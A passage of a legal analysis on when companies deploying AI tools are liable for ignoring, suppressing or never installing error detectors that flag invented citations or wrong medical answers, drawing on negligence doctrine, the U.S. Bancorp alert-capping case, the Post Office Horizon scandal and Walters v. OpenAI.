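For a firm that never installed the detector, B includes the cost of testing it on the firm's own work and checking what it flags, as well as the computation, which is nearly free. In the example, checking the flags saves $73,500 more than it costs for every 10,000 citations. The firm could spend up to that amount on buying and testing the detector before the precaution cost more than it saved.

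### Too many alarms

The worked example assumes that every check succeeds. Defendants will object that people who see too many false alarms stop paying attention, as doctors often do with drug alerts. But even if tired reviewers dismiss most flags, with $123 at stake per flag, a $10 check still pays for itself if it catches more than about 8% of the invented citations they see. Reviewers would have to be very inattentive to justify ignoring these flags altogether, although constant alarms could also distract staff from other errors, and the $10 doesn't include the cost of those errors.

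Having too many flags to check is a better argument for raising the threshold. If the firm had started with a lower threshold, the detector might have caught 180 of the 200 invented citations and wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine ones. The average expected loss across those 2,140 flags would have been $42 per flag, and a claimant might argue that the firm should have checked them all. Raising the threshold to the level in the main example removes 1,490 flags, only 20 of them correct. Checking those 1,490 would cost $14,900 and avoid $10,000 of loss. A client harmed by one of the 20 invented citations could therefore lose a negligence claim even after proving that the firm had suppressed the flag.

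*Carroll Towing* supports some limit on the duty to be vigilant. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and that the bargee had to go ashore at times. Hand required someone aboard only during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. By the same reasoning, a law firm might use alerts only for documents going to a court or a client, and not for rough internal notes.

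Overload may also shift blame from an employee to the firm. A junior lawyer who misses the fortieth flag of the afternoon may have been as careful as anyone could be in that position. The lawyer's exhaustion is a weaker excuse for the firm, because it chose the threshold for flags and the workload.

### What other professionals do

Courts rarely apply the Hand formula so directly to professionals. English courts judge them by what a reasonable body of the profession would do, a test from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that *Bolitho v. City & Hackney Health Authority* (1998) also requires the professional opinion to withstand logical analysis.

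*Bolam* alone would probably protect a solicitor who left an error detector off, as long as most solicitors did the same. Under *Bolitho*, the client can ask why they left it off. If the detector had performed no better than chance on English case law, leaving it off would be logical. If the solicitors disliked paying for checks, the $6,500 and $80,000 in the worked example would weaken their defence. But judges seldom reject professional opinion as illogical, so a claimant would need figures at least that lopsided.

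Under *Bolam*, a doctor is also not negligent if they consider a flag and reject it for reasons that responsible colleagues would accept, even if the flag turns out to be right. Failing to read a flag is harder to defend this way, because nobody made a judgment that colleagues could endorse. The defendant would have to show that responsible practitioners do not look at such flags.

The best-known exception to the American reliance on professional custom is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had glaucoma, in which rising pressure in the eye damages the optic nerve (Hunter, 1974). Her ophthalmologists had not tested the pressure in time to prevent permanent damage. They argued that their profession did not routinely test patients under 40 because the disease was so rare at that age. The court held them negligent as a matter of law even though they had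 followed standard practice.

The low base rate therefore did not protect the doctors in *Helling v. Carey* from liability. Justice Utter, concurring, wrote that such a duty could arise where a simple, harmless test gives definitive results and early detection prevents irreversible damage. He was uneasy about appearing to blame doctors who had taken all the precautions their profession usually prescribed.

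A claimant could cite *Helling* against a whole profession that leaves an inexpensive detector off. But a detector whose flags are wrong three times out of four is far from a definitive test. Looking up a citation does give a definite answer, so *Helling* better supports an argument for citation checks than one for detectors. The same court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the *Helling* rule had survived a later Washington statute, but the rule remains an exception to the usual American approach.

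### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the taskforce's July 2026 statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, applies the English professional standard to AI. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to the extracts in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the statement describes AI as a tool like any other. A professional can be negligent for using it badly, or for not using it when a reasonable colleague of comparable rank and specialism would have. Whether a professional was negligent depends on guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent practitioners do.

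Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the statement's three examples of failing to use AI. In the first, a radiologist does not use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. In the second, a solicitor does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents. In the third, an auditor does not use AI to look for anomalies and fraud in a business with so many similar transactions that people could not review them individually.

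The auditor's position is closest to that of a deployer with an unused error detector. Nobody can check every transaction, so the auditor must choose between checking those a system flags and checking some other sample. An auditor who ran the system and then ignored its flags would probably be in a worse legal position than one who never had it. CCAB's *Case study 2 professional accountant in practice AI in audit evidence collection*, from an umbrella group of accountancy bodies, calls for additional manual testing of transactions that the AI has flagged as high risk. A court would give this professional guidance weight when deciding what a reasonable auditor does.

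Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) links the radiologist example to *Bolitho*, so that a radiologist is open to criticism if the decision not to use the system does not withstand logical analysis. But the system in the example is extremely effective, and current error detectors are not, at least on unfamiliar material. The example therefore supports a duty to install a detector only where there is good evidence that it works on the deployer's own kind of work. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz distinguishes transparency before a system goes into use from the ability to interpret its outputs afterwards, and uses this distinction to work out when clinicians may, must or must not rely on a system.

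The statement is firmer on tools already in use. A professional who does not oversee an AI system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent", and oversight may include identifying and dealing with the risk of errors. A solicitor who never looks at the flags a research tool displays would struggle to argue that they had overseen its outputs.

Some organisations may be liable even without a finding that they unreasonably ignored a flag. A hospital's duty to its patients, for example, is "non-delegable", meaning the hospital cannot hand it to somebody else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement added an analysis of such duties and also cites an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.

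If the courts agree, a patient harmed by an NHS trust's AI tool would not have to argue about the Hand formula or *Bolam*. The flag would matter afterwards, when the trust tried to recover the compensation from the developer. Clyde & Co say it could do this through an indemnity in the purchase contract or a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A trust that had ignored the developer's warnings would presumably recover less.

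A claimant who ignores a flag can also recover less, because contributory negligence reduces damages to reflect the claimant's own fault, though it never eliminates them. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the statement gives the example of a user who fails to follow an AI system's warnings. A law firm suing its research vendor over an invented citation could therefore lose part of its damages if the vendor had displayed a flag and the firm ignored it. The vendor could not make this argument if it had computed the score but hidden it.

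### Would acting on the flag have prevented the harm?

A claimant who proves that the defendant should have acted on a flag must also prove that doing so would have made a difference. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like the evening one. The *Hooper*'s master said much the same, but the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning", so Hand gave the answer less weight. Questions about flags need similar care. It is more useful to ask a lawyer whether they would have looked up a citation with a 25% chance of being fabricated, on a day when the tool had flagged many others. Almost any lawyer will claim that they would have looked up a citation marked as fabricated.

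In England, the claimant does not have to rely on the defendant's account of what it would have done. Clyde & Co describes the test as what would probably have happened with reasonable care. A firm therefore does not help its case by insisting that its lawyers ignored every flag, if reasonable lawyers would have checked. A vendor that hid its flags is better placed to argue that they would have been ignored, because the claimant has to show how the customer would have reacted. If the vendor's records showed that customers dismissed nearly all such alerts unread, alarm overload would give it a causation defence.

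If a detector ran, its log should show whether it flagged the error, but if the firm never installed one, the claimant has to work out what it would have shown. Clyde & Co warn that this may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if used properly. Law Gazette reports the taskforce authors' view that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions.

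Error detectors are an easier case than most because they score existing text. If the parties still have the text and can obtain the same detector, an expert can run it again. Otherwise, the claimant might rely on the detector's general recall, which is weaker evidence than a rerun on the citation itself. Civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, so a recall of 72% would help the claimant. A recall of 39%, which semantic entropy achieved on long answers, would suggest that the detector would probably have missed the error.

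Acting on a flag may prevent only part of the loss. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand treated the damage from the barge's collision with a tanker separately from the damage caused by its sinking. The bargee could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, since the men handling the ropes would have ignored his protests. The barge's owner therefore recovered the collision damage in full. But a bargee on board could have found the leak and called for help, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

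The client's losses in the *Varghese* example would divide in a similar way. Restrepo and colleagues list dismissal, sanctions, the loss of a claim and extra legal expense among the harms that can support a malpractice suit. Checking the citation would have avoided the sanctions and the expense of defending a false filing, but probably not the loss of a claim that was already out of time.

When several parties' breaches combined to cause harm and no single breach was necessary or sufficient, English courts sometimes accept that a defendant "materially contributed" to it. Mishcon de Reya note that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. This approach might help a patient harmed after a vendor, a hospital and a doctor each overlooked a different weak signal. The citation case is usually simpler, because a single check would have shown that the citation was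 invented.

Another party's carelessness does not necessarily excuse the defendant. The barges in *The T.J. Hooper* were in poor condition, and Hand accepted that sound barges would probably have survived the gale. The court still held each tug liable for half the loss of its barge. On that reasoning, a vendor that hid a high risk score could not escape liability simply because the lawyer should have checked the citation.

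## When does the law treat a company as knowing what its system flagged?

A company probably doesn't actually know about a warning score that no employee has read. A court can still decide that the company should have known about it, which is usually enough in negligence. Fraud and punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, require a worse state of mind, so it matters whether someone read the warning, deliberately avoided reading it, or never thought to look.

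Courts have not settled when a company is treated as knowing what its AI system logged. Two close precedents involve a bank that limited its own money-laundering alerts and a software supplier that kept a log of known errors while its customer prosecuted people using the software's figures.

### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through people, and American law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as their employer's knowledge. For some purposes, courts look only at what senior officials know, an approach Mukherjee and Chang call senior-officer attribution.

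An AI system is not a person in law, so its score is not knowledge until a human learns of it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an unread log is evidence of what a firm could foresee. If they are right, the log helps to prove that the firm should have known of a danger, but not that it did.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a seller knew of the buyers' mistake when its trading program sold them cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known. The program followed fixed rules, so the decision is a weaker guide to language models, whose developers cannot predict each answer.

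Even an employee who reads a flag may know less than a claimant will suggest. The earlier research tool's 650 flagged citations included 160 that were invented. A lawyer who reads one of those flags knows at most that the citation has about a 25% chance of being false. But a manager who has seen the detector's test results and all 650 flags can be almost certain that more than 100 of the citations are false. A firm can therefore know that its tool has a serious problem before anyone there knows of a particular error.

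### When nobody read the log

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone because a reasonable person in that position would have had it. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales and other commercial dealings, has an unusually specific version. Information an organisation receives takes effect, at the latest, when it would have reached the person handling the transaction if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and reasonably following them. The Code does not govern ordinary negligence claims, but its test suits unread logs well, and a hospital that sent its AI alerts to a mailbox nobody opened would fail it.

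American courts have sometimes gone further and added together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one thing and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

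Under this doctrine of collective knowledge, a court can combine an engineer's knowledge of the detector's results with a manager's knowledge that customers relied on the tool. The doctrine is of little use when a score exists only on a server, because no employee knows the score. Courts are also reluctant to use it to find that a company had a guilty mind when no individual employee did. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to do so in a 2010 case about false claims for government money, and English judges took the same view of fraud in *Armstrong v Strain* in the early 1950s.

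Wilful blindness covers people who suspect the truth and arrange not to find out. The leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), concerned a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Being careless, or even knowingly running a substantial risk, is not enough.

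Wilful blindness fits a dispute about a company's general practice better than one about a single output. If a flag has a 25% chance of being right, a manager who sees it may not believe there is a "high probability" that the particular citation is false. It is easier to show that a manager believed the tool regularly invented cases and switched off the reports to avoid having proof.

The four ways of not acting compare as follows.

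| | Actual knowledge | Collective knowledge | Wilful blindness | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | Yes, of the warning | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Yes |
| Unread | Usually not | Only what employees saw elsewhere | If staff avoided the log because they expected bad news | Yes, if a reasonable firm would have looked |
| Suppressed | Of any results that prompted the change | Can link those results to the person who made the change | Often the best fit | Likely, if the lost flags were worth checking |
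| Never installed | No | Can combine complaints about errors | Only if the firm refused a detector to avoid confirming what it believed | Only if a reasonable firm would have installed one |

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had actual knowledge of the violent messages, which is not the same as knowing that the user would attack someone.

### Punitive damages and fraud

A client who wants compensation for a lawyer's carelessness only needs to prove constructive knowledge. Punitive damages can make a case far more expensive for the defendant, and most American states reserve them for conduct worse than negligence. California's statute requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's rights or safety.

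A company is liable for punitive damages in California only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, or knowingly authorised or approved the conduct. A junior engineer seeing the scores and telling nobody would not normally be enough, but a memo reporting them to a vice-president might be. In *Grimshaw*, the case about Ford's fuel systems, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. The evidence included what Ford's management knew from its own crash tests.

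English courts seldom award exemplary damages, their equivalent of punitive damages. One of the few categories that allows them, from *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), covers a defendant who calculated that the profit from a wrong would exceed the compensation. A vendor could fall into this category if it hid its flags after calculating that showing them would lose it more in sales than hiding them would cost in claims. A vendor that never opened the log could not, because it would have made no such calculation.

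Fraud requires a false statement as well as a guilty state of mind. Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), still the English test, the speaker must know the statement is false, lack belief in its truth, or make it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. If a salesperson tells a law firm that a research tool does not invent cases, and honestly believes it, an unread log at head office does not make the statement fraudulent. The company's legal risk is much greater if the person who approved the sales script had seen the log.

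### U.S. Bancorp's capped alerts

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, failed in all four ways to act on its warnings. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the facts in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, part of a 2018 agreement that deferred its prosecution.

From 2004 the bank used software that scored each transaction for how unusual it was for the customer. The bank had the software produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than investigating everything above a chosen level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also had 22 rules that searched for suspicious patterns, and it capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. A document from 2005 described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had 32 investigators and over $340 billion in assets.

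The bank knew from its own tests that the caps were excluding alerts about suspicious activity. Investigators reviewed samples of alerts that fell just below the cut-off. By October 2009 they had reviewed 47, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to tell the government about possible crime. The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme gave the rate as 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. By November 2011 the average rates for the four rules under test ranged from 30% to 80%.

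By those figures, about a third or more of the alerts the bank was discarding deserved a report. The law firm in the earlier example, by contrast, could defend raising its threshold on cost, because only 20 of the 1,490 flags it lost were correct.

In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was a pretext. The bank later agreed that it stopped them mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to handle. Stopping a test because of its results looks much like the deliberate step that *Global-Tech* requires, although the bank had already learned enough for a finding of actual knowledge. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, says that the bank "knew" its suppression was causing it to miss suspicious transactions.

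In June 2013 the bank's system raised alerts on wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. The bank also let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, even though it knew its software would not monitor those transfers. In 2012 it handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions, about half of them for non-customers.

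The clearest override involved Scott Tucker, a customer with an illegal payday-lending business. In April 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals from his brother's account. An analyst asked the branch to explain them, and an employee there replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The analyst closed the alert without getting an answer or filing a report. Elsewhere in the bank, Tucker's relationship manager had watched his motor-racing team, which Tucker funded from accounts nominally belonging to Native American tribes, and the bank had received subpoenas about his businesses. Under the *Bank of New England* approach, a court could combine these facts when deciding what the bank knew.

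When the bank later re-examined six-month periods without the caps and other gaps, it found 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. It filed about one report for every 11 additional alerts, so many of them were probably false alarms, but this did not excuse the bank for suppressing them.

The Federal Reserve (2018) lists a $528 million forfeiture to the Justice Department, along with penalties of $185 million from FinCEN and $75 million from another bank regulator. Some of these amounts overlapped, and the law firm Paul, Weiss puts the total at $613 million in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

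The case is a weaker precedent for AI deployers than you might expect from the sums involved. Banks have a statutory duty to monitor transactions, and must report one if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that it involves illegal funds, so the rule itself covers constructive knowledge. A law firm has no comparable duty to run an error detector. FinCEN notes that "willful" in its civil cases covers reckless disregard as well as wilful blindness, so its finding against the bank would not automatically satisfy *Global-Tech*. The bank settled, so no court tested the reasoning at trial.

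The bank also deceived people. Its chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive, and compliance staff kept them from the regulator. A deployer that openly recorded why it chose a threshold, and kept testing it, would be in a much better position even if the threshold turned out to be too high.

### The Post Office's known errors

The Post Office affair shows what can happen when a supplier has the warnings and its customer relies on the output. Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract with the Post Office, and from 2000 they used Horizon, an accounting system operated by Fujitsu. At the end of each four- or five-week trading period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs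 ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction.

Fujitsu's support staff kept a record of faults and how to deal with them, listed in the High Court (2019) glossary as the Known Error Log. A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued, and Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. In answer to one of the agreed questions, he also found that Horizon itself did not alert sub-postmasters to such bugs.

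In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug called the "receipts and payments mismatch". A note of the discussion warned that news of the bug might affect current legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Fraser found that entry very concerning, because parties to a case have duties to disclose such evidence. The people at that meeting had actual knowledge of a specific fault and of why it mattered to those cases.

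In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at least should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. It found more firmly that a number of employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the version introduced in 2010 sometimes showed gains and losses that were not real.

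The words "or at least should have known" would matter little to a negligence claim but a great deal to a charge of perjury, which requires a witness to make a statement that they know is false or do not believe. Police said at the end of November 2026 that their investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. The inquiry's first volume deals mainly with the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. The rest of the report is late. The inquiry did not plan to send warning letters to those it might criticise until January 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

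A deployer's lawyer will point out that engineers who have reproduced a software bug know it exists, whereas a detector's score may be a false alarm. But nobody could tell from the Known Error Log alone that a bug had caused a particular branch's shortfall. A detector's flag does point to a particular output, though it may be wrong about it. Both are good reasons to investigate before blaming somebody, but neither is proof on its own.

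Fujitsu ran Horizon for the Post Office, and a supplier's knowledge does not automatically count as its customer's. Fujitsu charged for some requests for audit data, and the parties disputed whether this discouraged the Post Office from asking. A law firm that has to pay its vendor for detector logs might face the same question. If the firm had already heard complaints about invented cases, the cost of the logs would be a poor reason for not requesting them.

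### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts made it harder for sub-postmasters to challenge Horizon by presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required anyone relying on a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000, and the common-law presumption took its place.

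In January 2025, the UK Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* to seek views on changing the presumption. According to DIGIT, the government's position was that the Post Office injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new presumption could not prevent. That is partly right, but a defendant cannot easily produce evidence of a fault when the other side holds the fault log, and the old rule would have required the prosecution to address the system's reliability first.

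In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a clause that would have abolished the presumption and required court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. By then peers expected the government to change the procedure rules but keep the presumption. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review, citing AI hallucinations and deepfakes (Hansard, 2026).

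An AI deployer's internal warning signal is the kind of contrary evidence that can defeat the presumption. A prosecutor relying on an AI system's output would struggle to call that output reliable if the system's own detector had flagged it. The presumption helps much less in proving that a flag was right, because a detector can work as designed even when most of its flags are false alarms.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

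American law on child abuse material offers a simpler model. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The section does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure.

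The law does not require providers to search, and one reason is constitutional. If it did, courts might treat providers as government agents, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches would then apply.

An employee who opens a flagged image and recognises apparent abuse has the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. It is less clear whether a computer match is enough when nobody has looked at the image. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments that matched images its employees had previously identified as abuse, but no employee had opened the attachments themselves. The appeal court held that the police needed a warrant to open them, but did not decide whether Google had been obliged to report them.

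A match with a known image is also close to certain. A classifier score of 0.6 for a new image or a conversation leaves far more doubt, and the statute sets no probability threshold for knowledge.

A similar law for AI errors would require a vendor to disclose the false citations its staff had found, without requiring it to run a detector. The vendor would clearly be liable for overriding a warning, but not for never installing a detector. A provider can apparently stop scanning for abuse material even after its scans have found some, as long as it reports what it already knows. The same rule would encourage suppression, because an AI vendor whose detector produced embarrassing findings would have a reason to turn it off.

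## Who must tell the user or client that an output was flagged?

No American decision has yet required a company to tell a user that its own detector flagged an answer. The best argument for such a duty comes from product liability law, which requires sellers to warn of foreseeable dangers. If a professional stands between the seller and the person at risk, the seller can often warn the professional instead, but a seller that hides its flags has not warned the professional either.

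*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes how researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the covid treatment Paxlovid with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but an ingredient in Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose a detector had scored that answer as probably wrong, and the company had displayed the answer without the score.

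Product liability fits this example better than it fits the invented citation, because the main American rules on warnings cover harm to people or property. A client who loses only money usually has to sue the lawyer.

### Warnings at the time of sale and afterwards

Section 2(c) of the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement covers warnings at the time of sale. Under it, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

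When a hospital buys a drug-advice tool, the vendor knows that some answers will be wrong, that its detector will flag many of them, and that doctors will not see the flags, even though it can't predict a specific error, such as a wrong answer about verapamil six months later. A claimant could therefore argue that the tool was defective from the start. If courts treated each new answer from an online service as a separate distribution, section 2(c) might apply to each flag individually, but that reading is untested.

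Section 10 covers dangers that emerge after the sale. A seller has to give a warning if four conditions are met:

- The seller is aware of a serious risk that the product will injure people or damage property, or ought to be aware of it.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
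- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted these principles in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001). Lewis lost four fingers in a snow blower that Ariens had made in 1966. He had bought it second-hand from a friend's sister in 1982, after studies from 1971 and 1975 had described similar accidents and recommended warnings. The court held that Ariens had no duty to warn him after the sale, because he belonged to a group too large and scattered for the company to identify.

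An online AI service can identify the account that received a flagged answer and put a warning beside the answer at almost no cost. If a doctor asked the question, the service may not know who the patient is, but the restatement's commentary allows a seller to warn anyone who can reduce the risk, which in this case is the doctor.

The first condition covers constructive knowledge, so an unread log could satisfy it. One flag on an unimportant answer would not show a substantial risk, but hundreds of flags on answers about drug interactions might. The Massachusetts court also limited the duty to dangers and excluded safety improvements. So a vendor that develops a good detector after selling its tool would not have to tell earlier customers about the detector, but it might have to tell them about errors the detector revealed.

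States differ on whether there is a duty to warn users after a sale. Iowa has adopted the section 10 principles, while a federal appeals court predicted in 1998 that Nebraska would impose no such duty. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the maker of a ventilator's motor did not have to warn users of a possible fire hazard after the sale.

A claimant also has to prove that a warning would have made a difference. Ramakrishnan notes that some American judges apply a "heeding presumption", which lets a claimant reach a jury on fairly weak evidence that they would have followed an adequate warning. The presumption makes it harder for a vendor that hid its flags to argue that customers would have ignored them anyway.

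### Can a developer leave the warning to the professional?

Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The rule assumes that the doctor can judge the risk for a particular patient and decide what to pass on.

Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression. She alleged that the device's maker had not told her doctor that the device could cause permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court of California rejected her argument that the maker's failure to warn the doctor created a duty to warn her directly. The court also made clear that a maker that fails to warn the doctor adequately has breached a duty to the patient, who can still sue if the breach caused an injury.

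By the same reasoning, a developer that hid a risk score from the doctor could not defend itself by saying that the doctor was the right person to warn. Its better defence is that makers do not have to warn of risks the medical profession already knows about, and doctors know that AI makes mistakes. A court would have to decide how specifically to describe the risk, because doctors may know that these tools sometimes miss drug interactions without knowing that the detector had flagged the answer about verapamil.

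Himes also had trouble proving causation, because her doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The court held that she could still succeed by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused. A patient harmed by the verapamil error would usually have a simpler case, since a doctor who saw the flag could look up the combination and change the prescription. The court did not decide what happens if the doctor would never have read the warning. A vendor would argue that the doctor would not have read it if doctors routinely dismissed its alerts.

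Utah has applied similar reasoning outside medicine. ALI's *The Institute in the Courts* (2022) summarises a case in which a passenger and the driver both fell from a fishing boat. The driver was not wearing the cord that stops the engine, and the unmanned boat circled back and hit the passenger. Utah's Supreme Court held that a maker may rely on somebody else to pass on a warning if that is reasonable. Relevant factors include how serious the danger is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the maker could effectively warn the user directly.

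The Utah court described a learned intermediary as a sophisticated party, or one whose knowledge is "equal to that of the supplier". A doctor or lawyer who cannot see the score does not know what the vendor knows. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the learned intermediary rule fits generative AI badly because the developer is better placed than the clinician to detect a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence. The argument is persuasive for a complicated diagnosis, but less so for a legal citation that a lawyer can look up in a minute.

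Etkin and Joralemon write that when a patient asks a chatbot a question with no intermediary, the developer owes its duty directly to the patient, though courts have not settled which kind of claim applies. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it.

Once a doctor has received a warning, the duty to inform the patient passes to the doctor. The doctor wouldn't have to report every flag, because checking a flag and prescribing a different drug removes the danger and may leave the patient with no decision to make.

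### General notices and *Walters v. OpenAI*

Developers commonly tell all users that AI can make mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court gave such notices considerable weight. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

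Walters sued for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

The case gives general notices only limited support because, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) points out, the court also relied on warnings specific to Riehl's conversation. ChatGPT had indicated that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Those messages gave him reason to distrust this particular summary.

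If OpenAI's system had also scored the embezzlement claim as probably false without showing Riehl the score, Walters would have had a stronger argument about fault. He would still have lost, because Riehl would have seen the same text and reached the same conclusion, and Walters would have had no damages.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was. The court also noted that he had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher would have used. A hidden score would have let him propose a procedure, such as withholding accusations of crime that score above a threshold, but he would still have needed evidence that reasonable companies do this.

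As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A score that nobody read cannot have made anyone doubt the statement. The court relied on unrebutted expert evidence that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Goldman reads the decision as implying that these efforts rule out actual malice altogether. That result would be surprising if executives had read the flags and ordered staff to hide them.

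Google has been less successful so far. In July 2026 it failed to get a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving actual malice, which relies on incriminating statements that a chatbot allegedly made about its maker. A chatbot may invent such statements, so a score recorded when the false statement appeared would be better evidence.

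A user also learns more from a flag than from a general notice. In the earlier example of a law firm with 10,000 citations, the lawyer learns from the notice, at best, that each citation has a 2% chance of being false. The flags separate the citations into a small group with a 25% chance of being false and a much larger group with a chance of about 0.4%.

Claimants are likely to rely on this difference. Reed Smith, in *AI enters the exam room*, expects them to argue that a notice saying a health tool is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is inadequate. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, says disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. She adds that a claimant like Walters might also fail in England, because defamation there requires serious harm to reputation and the only person who read the statement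 did not believe it.

### Showing, withholding or checking the answer

A claimant can also treat the missing flag as a design defect. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, quoted in course notes from NYU Law, the claimant must show that there was a reasonable alternative design and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

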